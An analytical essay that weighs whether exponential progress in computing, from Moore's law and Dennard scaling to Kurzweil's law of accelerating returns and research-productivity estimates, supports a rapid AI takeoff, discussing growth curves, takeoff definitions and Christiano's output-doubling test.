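# Exponential technological progress as evidence for rapid AI takeoff

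## The argument from exponential progress, and what it would have to show

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches people to AI far more capable than they are. A takeoff is rapid if it lasts months or a few years, and slow if it lasts decades. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so people estimate its speed from the record of earlier technology. They have drawn two opposite conclusions from that record, above all from computing, which has improved exponentially for about sixty years.

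Some conclude from exponential trends in computing that a rapid takeoff is likely. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), quantifies these trends. The computation that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the last decade, investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. Ten more years at that pace would bring a ten-billion-fold increase. The argument also depends on the claim that human ability is not a natural stopping point, so systems that approach it this quickly should surpass it just as quickly.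 Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near the human level is unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, bases his forecast of a technological "singularity" on a longer series of the same kind.

Others argue from everyday products that exponential inputs yield only modest gains in what a product can do, and that AI will likewise improve a little with each release, over decades. This year's phone has a faster chip than last year's but does much the same jobs. If exponential progress in components regularly produced leaps in what products can do, buyers would have noticed by now. The view has serious defenders, and Genewein and colleagues themselves leave open that human-level AI will be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt.

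Both sides can agree on how fast chips improve, but they disagree about how computation turns into ability. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase adds the same fixed amount, so progress is linear. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes, and anything between them, possible.

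### Three growth curves

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each period. It follows the equation $dN/dt = N/T$, where $N$ is the quantity and $T$ is a constant that sets the pace. The solution is $N(t) = N_0 e^{t/T}$, where $N_0$ is the starting value. The doubling time is constant, at about $0.69\,T$. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, gives a rule of thumb for estimating it by dividing 72 by the percentage growth per period. For example, something that grows 6% a year doubles in about twelve years.

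The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst argued that exponential growth must slow as resources run out, and described this with an S-curve, or logistic curve, given by $dN/dt = (N/T)(1 - N/K)$, where $K$ is the ceiling. While $N$ is a small fraction of $K$, the factor $(1 - N/K)$ is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. The percentage growth rate has fallen by half when $N$ reaches half of $K$, and growth nearly stops as $N$ approaches $K$. The solution is $N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N_0 - 1)e^{-t/T})$.

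In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity. The equation is $dN/dt = N^2/C$, where $C$ is a constant, and the solution, $N(t) = C/(t_s - t)$, reaches infinity at the finite date $t_s$. Each doubling takes half the time left before $t_s$, so each takes half as long as the one before.

The table compares a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year with an S-curve that has the same start, the same initial pace and a ceiling of 1,000. The last column reverses the sign of the term that slows growth in Verhulst's equation, giving $dN/dt = (N/T)(1 + N/1000)$. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses this equation for growth that begins as an exponential and ends as a hyperbola.

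| Year | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | Exponential | Exponential turning hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 344 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | infinite just before year 10 |
| 15 | 970 | 32,768 | |

After five years, each of the three curves is within about 3% of the next. Few measurements of technology are that precise, so an observer in year 5 could not tell which curve the quantity was following. By year 10, one curve has begun to level off and another has no finite value.

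Exponential growth in anything physical surely becomes an S-curve eventually, and people often say so in answer to forecasts of exponential growth, but this fact does little to predict when growth will slow. In the example, raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 moves the value in year 5 only from 31.0 to 31.9, but delays the halfway point by more than three years. A commenter on the LessWrong post *All exponentials are eventually s curves* likewise complained from experience that forecasters who rely on this fact tend to be as wrong as those who ignore it.

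Growth can also speed up after a long exponential. World population, on Yakovenko's fit, grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3,000 BCE. If it had stayed on that path, about 0.2 billion people would be alive today, a fortieth of the real number. Growth sped up instead, and from about 1700 to 2000 population followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve in 1960 and announced "doomsday" for 13 November 2026 (the exact day was a joke). Population then fell below the curve, from about 1993 according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) and after 2000 according to Yakovenko. The early exponential therefore gave a forecast that was far too low, and the hyperbola's was impossibly high even though it had fitted three centuries of data.

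A further difficulty is that exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, which is easy to miss because people often use "exponential" to mean "faster and faster". The doubling quantity above adds 1 in its first year and 512 in its tenth, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, it is a straight line whose slope does not change when it crosses the human level.

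A steady exponential can still produce a rapid takeoff if the doubling time is short and few doublings are needed. Suppose, for illustration, that ten doublings of some measure of ability separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If ability doubles every year, the takeoff lasts ten years; if it doubles every four months, the takeoff lasts a little over three. On a hyperbolic path where the first doubling takes a year and each one after takes half as long as the one before, all ten take just under two years. We can estimate the doubling time from past growth, but not the number of doublings remaining, and past growth gives little warning of a change in the rate.

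### AGI, ASI and the speed of a takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Neither term has an agreed threshold. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* collects some of the rival definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind grades systems on a scale from "emerging" to "superhuman", and it already rated ChatGPT as "emerging". The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea of AGI, arguing that different problems call for different abilities, some of them in tension with each other.

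The length of a takeoff depends on the thresholds chosen for its start and end, even if the technology develops in the same way. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish the work perhaps ten times sooner. The gap between those two levels is much larger than the gap between a top professional and something modestly better. Two forecasters who give different takeoff times may simply be using different thresholds.

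The words "slow" and "fast" cause the same trouble. In *Superintelligence* the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff, rapid by most people's standards, is only moderate on his scale. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed a test that needs no definition of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (The same ratio applies at other speeds, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.)

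An economy must grow about 19% a year to double in four years. At 3% a year, close to the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes about 24 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest growth in the history of the world economy, followed by even faster growth.

The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show that a takeoff can count as slow and still be fast. Suppose human workers produce one unit of output a year, AI is a perfect substitute for them, and AI output triples every year. In the year when AI output reaches 1, the world produces 2 units. A year later AI produces 3 and the world produces 4, so world output has doubled in one year for the first time. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced 1/81 of a unit and the world produced barely more than 1. World output therefore almost doubled over those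 four years, and slight growth in human output would make it a full doubling. The takeoff then counts as slow because output doubled over four years before it first doubled in one, even though AI went from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

In a study for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for times when the world economy failed Christiano's test, meaning that output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Estimates of output for those millennia are very rough. Still, a takeoff that failed the test would break a pattern that seems to have held for about five thousand years. This is some evidence for the gradual run-up Christiano expects, though it isn't evidence about AI specifically.

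World output is also a disputable measure. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that by the time growth figures show a new era has begun, the point of no return may already have passed. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a related objection from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a more abrupt takeoff than Christiano does. He argues that progress may look smooth in retrospect, once people know which quantity to plot, but not to those living through it. His point also counts against the shopper's inference, because a buyer's impression of this year's phone is only one of many possible measures of progress.

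### The four links

To get from exponential progress in computing to a rapid takeoff, four things have to hold:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper.
2. Developers use more and more of it to build and run AI.
3. The additional computation makes AI more capable.
4. More capable AI speeds up the further improvement of AI.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. Cheaper computation helps AI only if somebody pays to use it for AI, and a developer with enough money can use more computation even if prices don't fall. In the estimate by Genewein and colleagues, cheaper hardware contributes a factor of only 1.5 to the yearly growth factor of 11.25. The familiar improvement in chips is therefore a small part of the trend that the argument for a rapid takeoff now relies on.

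The effect of computation on capability is harder to measure, because capability has no natural unit. Genewein and colleagues take accelerating scores on many AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as a sign that capability has recently grown faster than linearly. But a rise from 40% to 50% on a benchmark need not represent the same advance as a rise from 80% to 90%, and no score can pass 100%. They also note that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate computation to performance, have predicted well over a limited range and have broken down in some cases.

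Even if cheaper chips, larger budgets and better models all continue on trend, the result may be only steady progress. Acceleration in the strict sense has to come from AI that improves AI, a process the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". Whether growth accelerates in this sense depends on $p$ in the equation $dN/dt = aN^p$, where $a$ is a positive constant. If $p$ equals 1, growth is exponential. If $p$ is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage rate keeps rising and $N$ goes to infinity at a finite date. If $p$ is below 1, the percentage rate falls. Help from AI raises $p$, while discoveries that take more and more effort lower it. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between these two forces and warn that the difference between them is hard to measure in the early phase, when forecasters most want to know it. They also expect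 friction to turn any hyperbolic phase into an S-curve well before infinity, though nobody can yet say at what point.

A takeoff can be rapid without near-infinite growth. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that in Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Progress in the model is continuous.

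The evidence from technology bears on some of these links more than others. Moore's law and Kurzweil's longer series concern the price of computation, and the growth of AI training runs shows how much computation developers use and why. Phones and gaming graphics cards test whether yearly products are a fair measure of the technology inside them. Three kinds of evidence concern capability: the reception of GPT-5 in 2025, the 2026 models that the public could not fully use, and the research organisation METR's time-horizon curve, which tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete. Only the record of AI systems doing AI research bears directly on whether AI has begun to speed up its own improvement.

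## Moore's law: an exponential kept up by growing effort

Moore's law is the most familiar exponential trend in computing, and people often cite it as proof that computation keeps getting cheaper. In its usual form, the law is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. (Transistors are the tiny electronic switches that make up processors and memory.) The law doesn't measure how fast the chip runs or how capable its software is.

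### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits. Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. But larger circuits fail more often in manufacture, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. Moore put the number of components that minimized this cost at 50 in 1965 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much, and 65,000 in 1975. His trend line passed through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

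Ten years later chips had roughly kept pace, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out why. Since 1959 the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold. Chips were about 20 times larger, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for a factor of 640, or a doubling about every 1.7 years. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called cleverness, mostly designs that wasted less space between components. He judged that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by 1980.

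Moore could predict this change of pace, which the straight line alone did not indicate, because he had looked at what was producing the growth.

### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard explained why in 1974. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, summarises his rule that power per unit of chip area stays constant if engineers lower the voltage in proportion to the transistor's dimensions.

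The power a transistor uses is proportional to $CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the number of times it switches per second. A new generation of chips typically shrinks every length to 0.7 times what it was, so a transistor takes up half the area. Under Dennard's rule, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 times their previous values, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to $0.7 \times 0.7^2 \times 1.4$, or about half, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors and give off the same heat as before.

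Chipmakers wanted more speed than the rule allows. Borkar, an engineer at Intel, found that clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, doubled in each generation instead of rising by the allowed 43%. Voltage also fell more slowly than the rule requires. In the 1990s, according to Horowitz (2014), voltage fell roughly in proportion to the square root of transistor size, while frequency rose with about the square of the factor by which transistors shrank. The table shows how these changes affected power.

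| Change per generation | Dennard's rule | Practice in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 0.84 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

Part of the speed-up of the 1990s therefore came from letting chips run hotter, which could not go on for long. Horowitz and colleagues report that power per unit area had risen thirtyfold by 2005.

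Then the supply voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and to switch quickly it needs a supply voltage well above that threshold. As engineers lower the threshold, the current leaking through transistors that should be off grows exponentially. How sharply a transistor turns off depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change that. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical floor for the supply voltage at about 1 volt. It also describes a second limit, in the insulating layer inside the transistor, which leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

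Dennard scaling ended around 2005 to 2007, and clock frequencies stopped rising around then. The Pentium 4 already ran at 3.2 gigahertz when ACM Queue discussed the problem, and processors today still run at less than 10 gigahertz.

The speed of a single core, the part of a processor that carries out one stream of instructions, has grown much more slowly since. In benchmark scores that the blog Nintil compared, Intel's processors improved about 1.5-fold between 2016 and 2020, or roughly 11% a year. AMD's improved sixfold, but from a much lower starting point. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, described single-core speed as "flat to declining", which is too pessimistic for at least some later years. But growth of 11% a year still means a doubling only every six or seven years, whereas clock frequency alone once doubled every two or three.

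Transistor counts kept rising through all of this, so whether the exponential seemed to have ended depended on whether progress was measured by clock speed or by transistor count. Designers put the additional transistors into more cores and specialised circuits, a shift that *CMOS 2.0* (2025) traces. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units at half speed use less power than one at full speed, but the work has to be divisible between them. Training an AI model divides well, so AI developers kept benefiting from additional transistors after many ordinary programs had stopped getting much faster.

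### Density and cost today

Transistor density still rises, but far more slowly than it used to. TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer of advanced chips, puts the logic density of its N3E process at about 1.6 times that of the earlier N5. Its successor, N2, entered volume production at the end of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, N2 fits only 15% more transistors than N3E into the same area of a typical mixed design, or up to 20% more for a chip with only logic. TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* projects a little over 20% more logic density than N2 for A14, which should enter production in 2028. At 20% every two and a half to three years, density takes about ten years to double.

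Memory is in a worse position. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that manufacturers can no longer shrink SRAM cells, the fast memory on the processor chip. The cost per byte of DRAM, a computer's main memory, has been flat for over a decade.

Engineers can also increase density by stacking circuits. Huawei can't get the lithography machines needed to make the smallest transistors, so it folded the circuits of its Kirin 2026 phone chip into vertically connected layers. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) reports a rise from roughly 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre in a single generation. These figures come from the chip's developers, and one large step doesn't establish a new trend, but it does show that density can still rise when shrinking slows.

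The cost per transistor, Moore's starting point, has probably stopped falling at the leading edge. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025), a semiconductor analyst who had championed the law for over forty years, said this part of it was dead because the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than the number of transistors on it. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's N5 process and will cost about $11 on A16, which follows N2. These estimates come from a proprietary model, and Bajarin is more confident in the direction of the change than in the exact figures.

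Reported prices also support this. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims cites a press report that a wafer (the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips) costs about 66% more on N2 than on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. N2 fits 15% to 20% more transistors per unit area, so each transistor would cost the buyer about 40% more. Transistor costs may have stopped falling about a decade earlier, at the 28-nanometre generation, according to a Google presentation quoted in Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate*.

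Despite this, computation may still be getting cheaper, because designers can still get more useful work out of each transistor, especially on AI chips. But "Moore's law continues" is now a poor argument that computation is getting cheaper.

### How much research the doubling took

Even while the doubling held, it took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The economists start from an identity:

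growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity here is the growth rate of the number of transistors on a processor, divided by the number of researchers. In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired. It therefore includes spending on laboratories and equipment, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers if they are paid less.

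A quantity that doubles every two years has a continuous growth rate of $\ln 2 / 2$, or about 35% a year, which compounds to an annual increase of 41%. Bloom and colleagues treat the 35% rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 and divide it by research effort to calculate research productivity.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of transistor count | 35% | 35% |
| Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
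| Growth per unit of research effort | 35% | 1.9% |

Research productivity thus fell by a factor of 18 in 43 years. This is a fall of almost 7% a year ($\ln 18 / 43 \approx 0.067$), so productivity halved about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues give 6.8%, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times as many researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and by 2014 the transistor count would have doubled about every 40 days.

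The factor of 18 is uncertain because it depends on which research spending is counted. Semiconductor firms also do research unrelated to fitting more transistors on a chip. When Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, the factor falls to 8. A broader count gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but that mostly reflects the growth of one company, which accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

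Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how further assumptions could remove the increase in research effort entirely. They start from the factor of 8 and halve it, assuming that much semiconductor research now goes into solar cells, sensors and other products. They then divide by four in case the most talented engineers have left for software, and halve the result because large old firms may be slower. That leaves half as many effective researchers as in 1971. None of these last three adjustments is based on a measurement of the chip industry, and Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant. Still, the exercise is a useful warning against relying on the exact number.

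Nintil's independent recalculation supports the paper's finding that research productivity fell. It covers only TSMC and the equipment makers, which manufacture chips or the tools for making them but don't design processors. Between 1995 and 2015, these firms' research spending rose more than fifteenfold and wages nearly doubled, which gives about 8.1 times as many effective researchers. Nintil treats this as agreement with the paper's lowest estimate, but that estimate covers 43 years rather than 20. If Moore's law doubling continued at its usual pace, research productivity at these firms fell by more than 10% a year.

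### DeLong's objection

The economist Brad DeLong objected that it is odd to expect constant percentage growth from constant effort. In *Must-Read*, DeLong (2017) was responding to an early draft that put the increase in researchers at a factor of 25. He counted 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which had made chips about 32 million times as dense, and asked why it should be surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as going from 1 to 2. In *Should-Read*, a second comment later that year, DeLong (2017) again asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

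Whether ideas look harder to find depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues define it as a fixed percentage increase in the number of transistors on a chip, which makes each researcher one-eighteenth as productive in 2014 as in 1971. Productivity rises if an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors. Guzey and colleagues calculate that chips gained about 1.16 million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, so with 18 times as many researchers, each was about 64,000 times as productive. Bloom and colleagues admit that their definition is one of convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

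I think DeLong is right about the word "harder" for anyone asking whether engineers have become less inventive. (The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Nintil quotes, likewise argues that we should expect steady progress from exponentially growing inputs by default.) But anyone who extends Moore's law into the future already assumes constant percentage growth, so it matters how much effort that growth required. With 18 times the research effort, the percentage growth rate would have risen 18-fold if each researcher had added a fixed percentage, while the number of transistors added each year would have risen only 18-fold if each had added a fixed number. The actual record fell between the two. Research effort doubled a little over four times while the transistor count doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of transistors.

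### What happens if the effort changes

This ratio gives a rough idea of how Moore's law would have gone with a different research effort. Nintil discusses a model in which research productivity declines as a power of the level already reached:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha A^{-\beta} S$$

Here $A$ is the transistor count, $S$ is the number of effective researchers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. One doubling of effort for every five doublings of transistors means that $\beta$ is about 0.19.

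If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the transistor count in this model would have grown about 1,100-fold by 2014, compared with about 3 million-fold on the actual trend, and by the end a doubling would have taken almost eight years. So the exponential held because firms kept expanding their research by about 7% a year, which they did because better chips brought in enough money to pay for it. That growth is getting harder to sustain. According to the consultancy Simon-Kucher, a dozen manufacturers competed at the leading edge in 2000 and only three do in 2026, while the most advanced lithography machines cost about $380 million each.

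Under the same equation, growth can also speed up. If research effort had doubled every year instead of every ten, the transistor count would eventually have doubled about every ten weeks. If each doubling of the transistor count had raised research effort by more than about 14%, growth would have become hyperbolic. This is why it matters so much whether AI can supply research effort.

I wouldn't take the ten weeks literally. The ratio of five to one comes from four decades of gradual expansion, and a sudden expansion would probably achieve less because many researchers would duplicate each other's work. As a robustness check, Bloom and colleagues assume that the output of ideas rises with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, so ten times as many researchers produce only 5.6 times as many ideas. Chipmakers also have to build factories and run wafers through them, and more researchers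 can shorten those steps only so far. The leakage that ended Dennard scaling is a physical limit too, and two decades of growing research have found ways around it but haven't brought back the old rise in clock speeds.

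## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and Nordhaus's test of it

Moore's law describes one kind of hardware, the integrated circuit, so computing could keep getting cheaper after it ends. Ray Kurzweil argues that computing has already kept improving exponentially through several changes of hardware, and that the pace of improvement keeps increasing. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and uses it to forecast human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045.

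### The claim and its dates

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil traced the pattern back to the first human technology and, before that, to biological evolution. He attributed it to positive feedback, in which the more capable methods produced by one stage help to create the next. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

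Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 buys. It starts with the electromechanical equipment that processed the 1890 American census, as he explained in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). On the website Edge, he lists five types of hardware since then: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. As each type nears its limits, the pressure to find a replacement grows. For instance, transistors took over when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still hold a vacuum inside them. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

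He fitted a curve to the chart in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. With $S$ for calculations per second per $1,000, the curve is

$$\log_{10} S = 6 \times 3.4^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} - 11$$

This is a double exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. It bends upward on a logarithmic scale, but unlike a hyperbola it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. The table gives some values of the formula and the resulting doubling times.

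| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | $10^{16}$ | 0.9 years |
| 2049 | $10^{26}$ | 0.7 years |

Kurzweil estimated that $10^{16}$ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what the human brain does. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power in 2023, and one cent buys it in 2037. In 2049, $1,000 buys the capacity of ten billion brains. He estimated that a detailed simulation of every connection between neurons would take about $10^{19}$ calculations per second, a thousand times more, but the curve reaches that level only about eight years later. Large errors in his estimate for the brain therefore change his dates little, as long as the curve holds.

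AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* also gives 2045 as Kurzweil's date for the singularity. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) said he meant the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that outsiders can hardly see past, although the word suggests a point where growth becomes infinite.

### How Kurzweil derives the law

The appendix also derives the curve from assumptions about knowledge. Let $V$ be the computing power a given sum buys, and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

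$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Substituting one equation into the other gives $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$, whose solution is the exponential $W = W_0 e^{c_1 c_2 t}$. Computing power then grows at the same constant percentage rate as $W$.

Nobody has measured $W$, and knowledge has no natural unit. The obvious measure of knowledge of how to build computers is how good the computers are. But then $V = c_1 W$ is true by definition, and the other equation becomes $dV/dt = c_1 c_2 V$, which is just the claim that computing power grows exponentially. The derivation shows that a certain kind of feedback would produce exponential growth, but it doesn't provide separate evidence that the feedback exists or has the assumed strength.

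Kurzweil calls his first equation conservative because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double performance, together they quadruple it. If innovations always combined this way, $V$ would rise exponentially with $W$, and knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil works through equations of this kind but rejects them, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with limited matter and energy and thinks the record fits a double exponential better.

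To get the double exponential he adds growing resources. Suppose the resources devoted to computation grow as $N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}$, and knowledge grows in proportion to both $N$ and $V$. Then

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}\, W, \qquad W = W_0 \exp\left[\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\left(e^{c_4 t} - 1\right)\right]$$

The percentage growth rate is now $c_1 c_2 c_3 e^{c_4 t}$, so it doubles every time resources double.

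Kurzweil reports that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005, so its growth rate roughly tripled. The equation predicts that resources roughly tripled too, but they grew far more. The world economy expanded more than tenfold over the century, and computing grew from a tiny part of it to a trillion dollars a year, by Kurzweil's estimate. Most of the extra spending must have offset something that the equation leaves out.

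The history of transistor counts is also evidence against Kurzweil's equation. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort rose 18-fold. If the equation were right, the growth rate of transistor counts would have risen 18-fold too, but it stayed about constant.

Kurzweil also reaches the same result with an argument about networks. He suggests that if a network with $n$ users is worth about $n \log n$, then knowledge might grow as $dW/dt = W + W \ln W$. (The solution he prints, $W = \exp(e^t)$, should be $\exp(e^t - 1)$, but both are double exponentials.) He chose the extra term because it reproduces the trend he had already found, so this argument isn't independent support either.

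| Step in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| Computing per dollar has grown roughly exponentially since about 1900 | Measured |
| The doubling time fell from three years to one by 2005 | Measured, but sensitive to the machines on the chart |
| Computing power is proportional to knowledge | Assumed |
| Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power | Assumed |
| Resources for computing grow exponentially | Broadly observed, but Kurzweil does not estimate the rate |
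| Each unit of resources stays as productive as before | Assumed, and hard to reconcile with the record |
| New hardware will continue the curve | Assumed from four earlier transitions |

Kling, an economist, objected to the last of these assumptions, that the cost of computing will keep falling at the old rate after chipmakers can no longer shrink transistors. Kurzweil names technologies that might replace transistors but gives no reason why they should improve at the same rate. Economists consider it dangerous to extrapolate a series from its past when the process behind it is changing. Kurzweil's equations don't distinguish between types of hardware, so they can't explain why a replacement should arrive on time.

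### Has computing kept to the curve?

In 2002 and 2003, the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi challenged claims of exponential growth in computing. Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used himself would never have existed. One, at MIT in 1967, ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars. The other, a recent purchase, ran a billion per second and cost $2,000.

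In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a survey written with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rieber concludes that Tuomi and Kurzweil were using "exponential" differently. Tuomi meant growth at a constant percentage rate, and he had never claimed that progress was linear. Kurzweil used the word loosely. His two computers show a huge improvement, about eight million-fold if the first one cost $4 million. But a curve of almost any shape can pass through two points, so they can't show whether the rate was constant, rising or falling.

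In *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil wrote that every aspect of information technology was growing exponentially. Rieber found several that were not:

- Clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil knew of the break, but his 2005 book still showed a projection to 2016, based on an industry forecast from 2002, that turned out far too high.
- The capacity of a DRAM chip, used for a computer's main memory, quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once.
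- The cost of SRAM, the faster memory used on processors, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.
- The cost of hard-drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years. Then floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and for some time afterwards they stayed fairly flat.

The doubling time for DRAM lengthened from a year and a half to two years and then to four, which is the opposite of accelerating returns. The LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that Kurzweil picked favourable examples and left out technologies that did not follow his law.

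The survey did find that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. This matters more to Kurzweil's argument than the exceptions do, since buyers care about how much computing they get, not clock speed. But Rieber couldn't find the sources of Kurzweil's data and had to use a different data set.

A few years later, AI Impacts found a slowdown even in this measure. In *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, Grace (2017) reported that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that the same drop in price now seemed to take about twelve. That is equivalent to the doubling time rising from 1.2 years to 3.6. Grace used the theoretical speed of graphics processors and a collection of benchmark results, and found so many conflicting figures that she called the conclusion tentative.

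Grace also noted why people can disagree about whether computing is on trend. A chart that covers ten or fifteen powers of ten shows a clear trend even if individual points are wrong by a factor of a thousand, but errors that large hide any change in the last few years.

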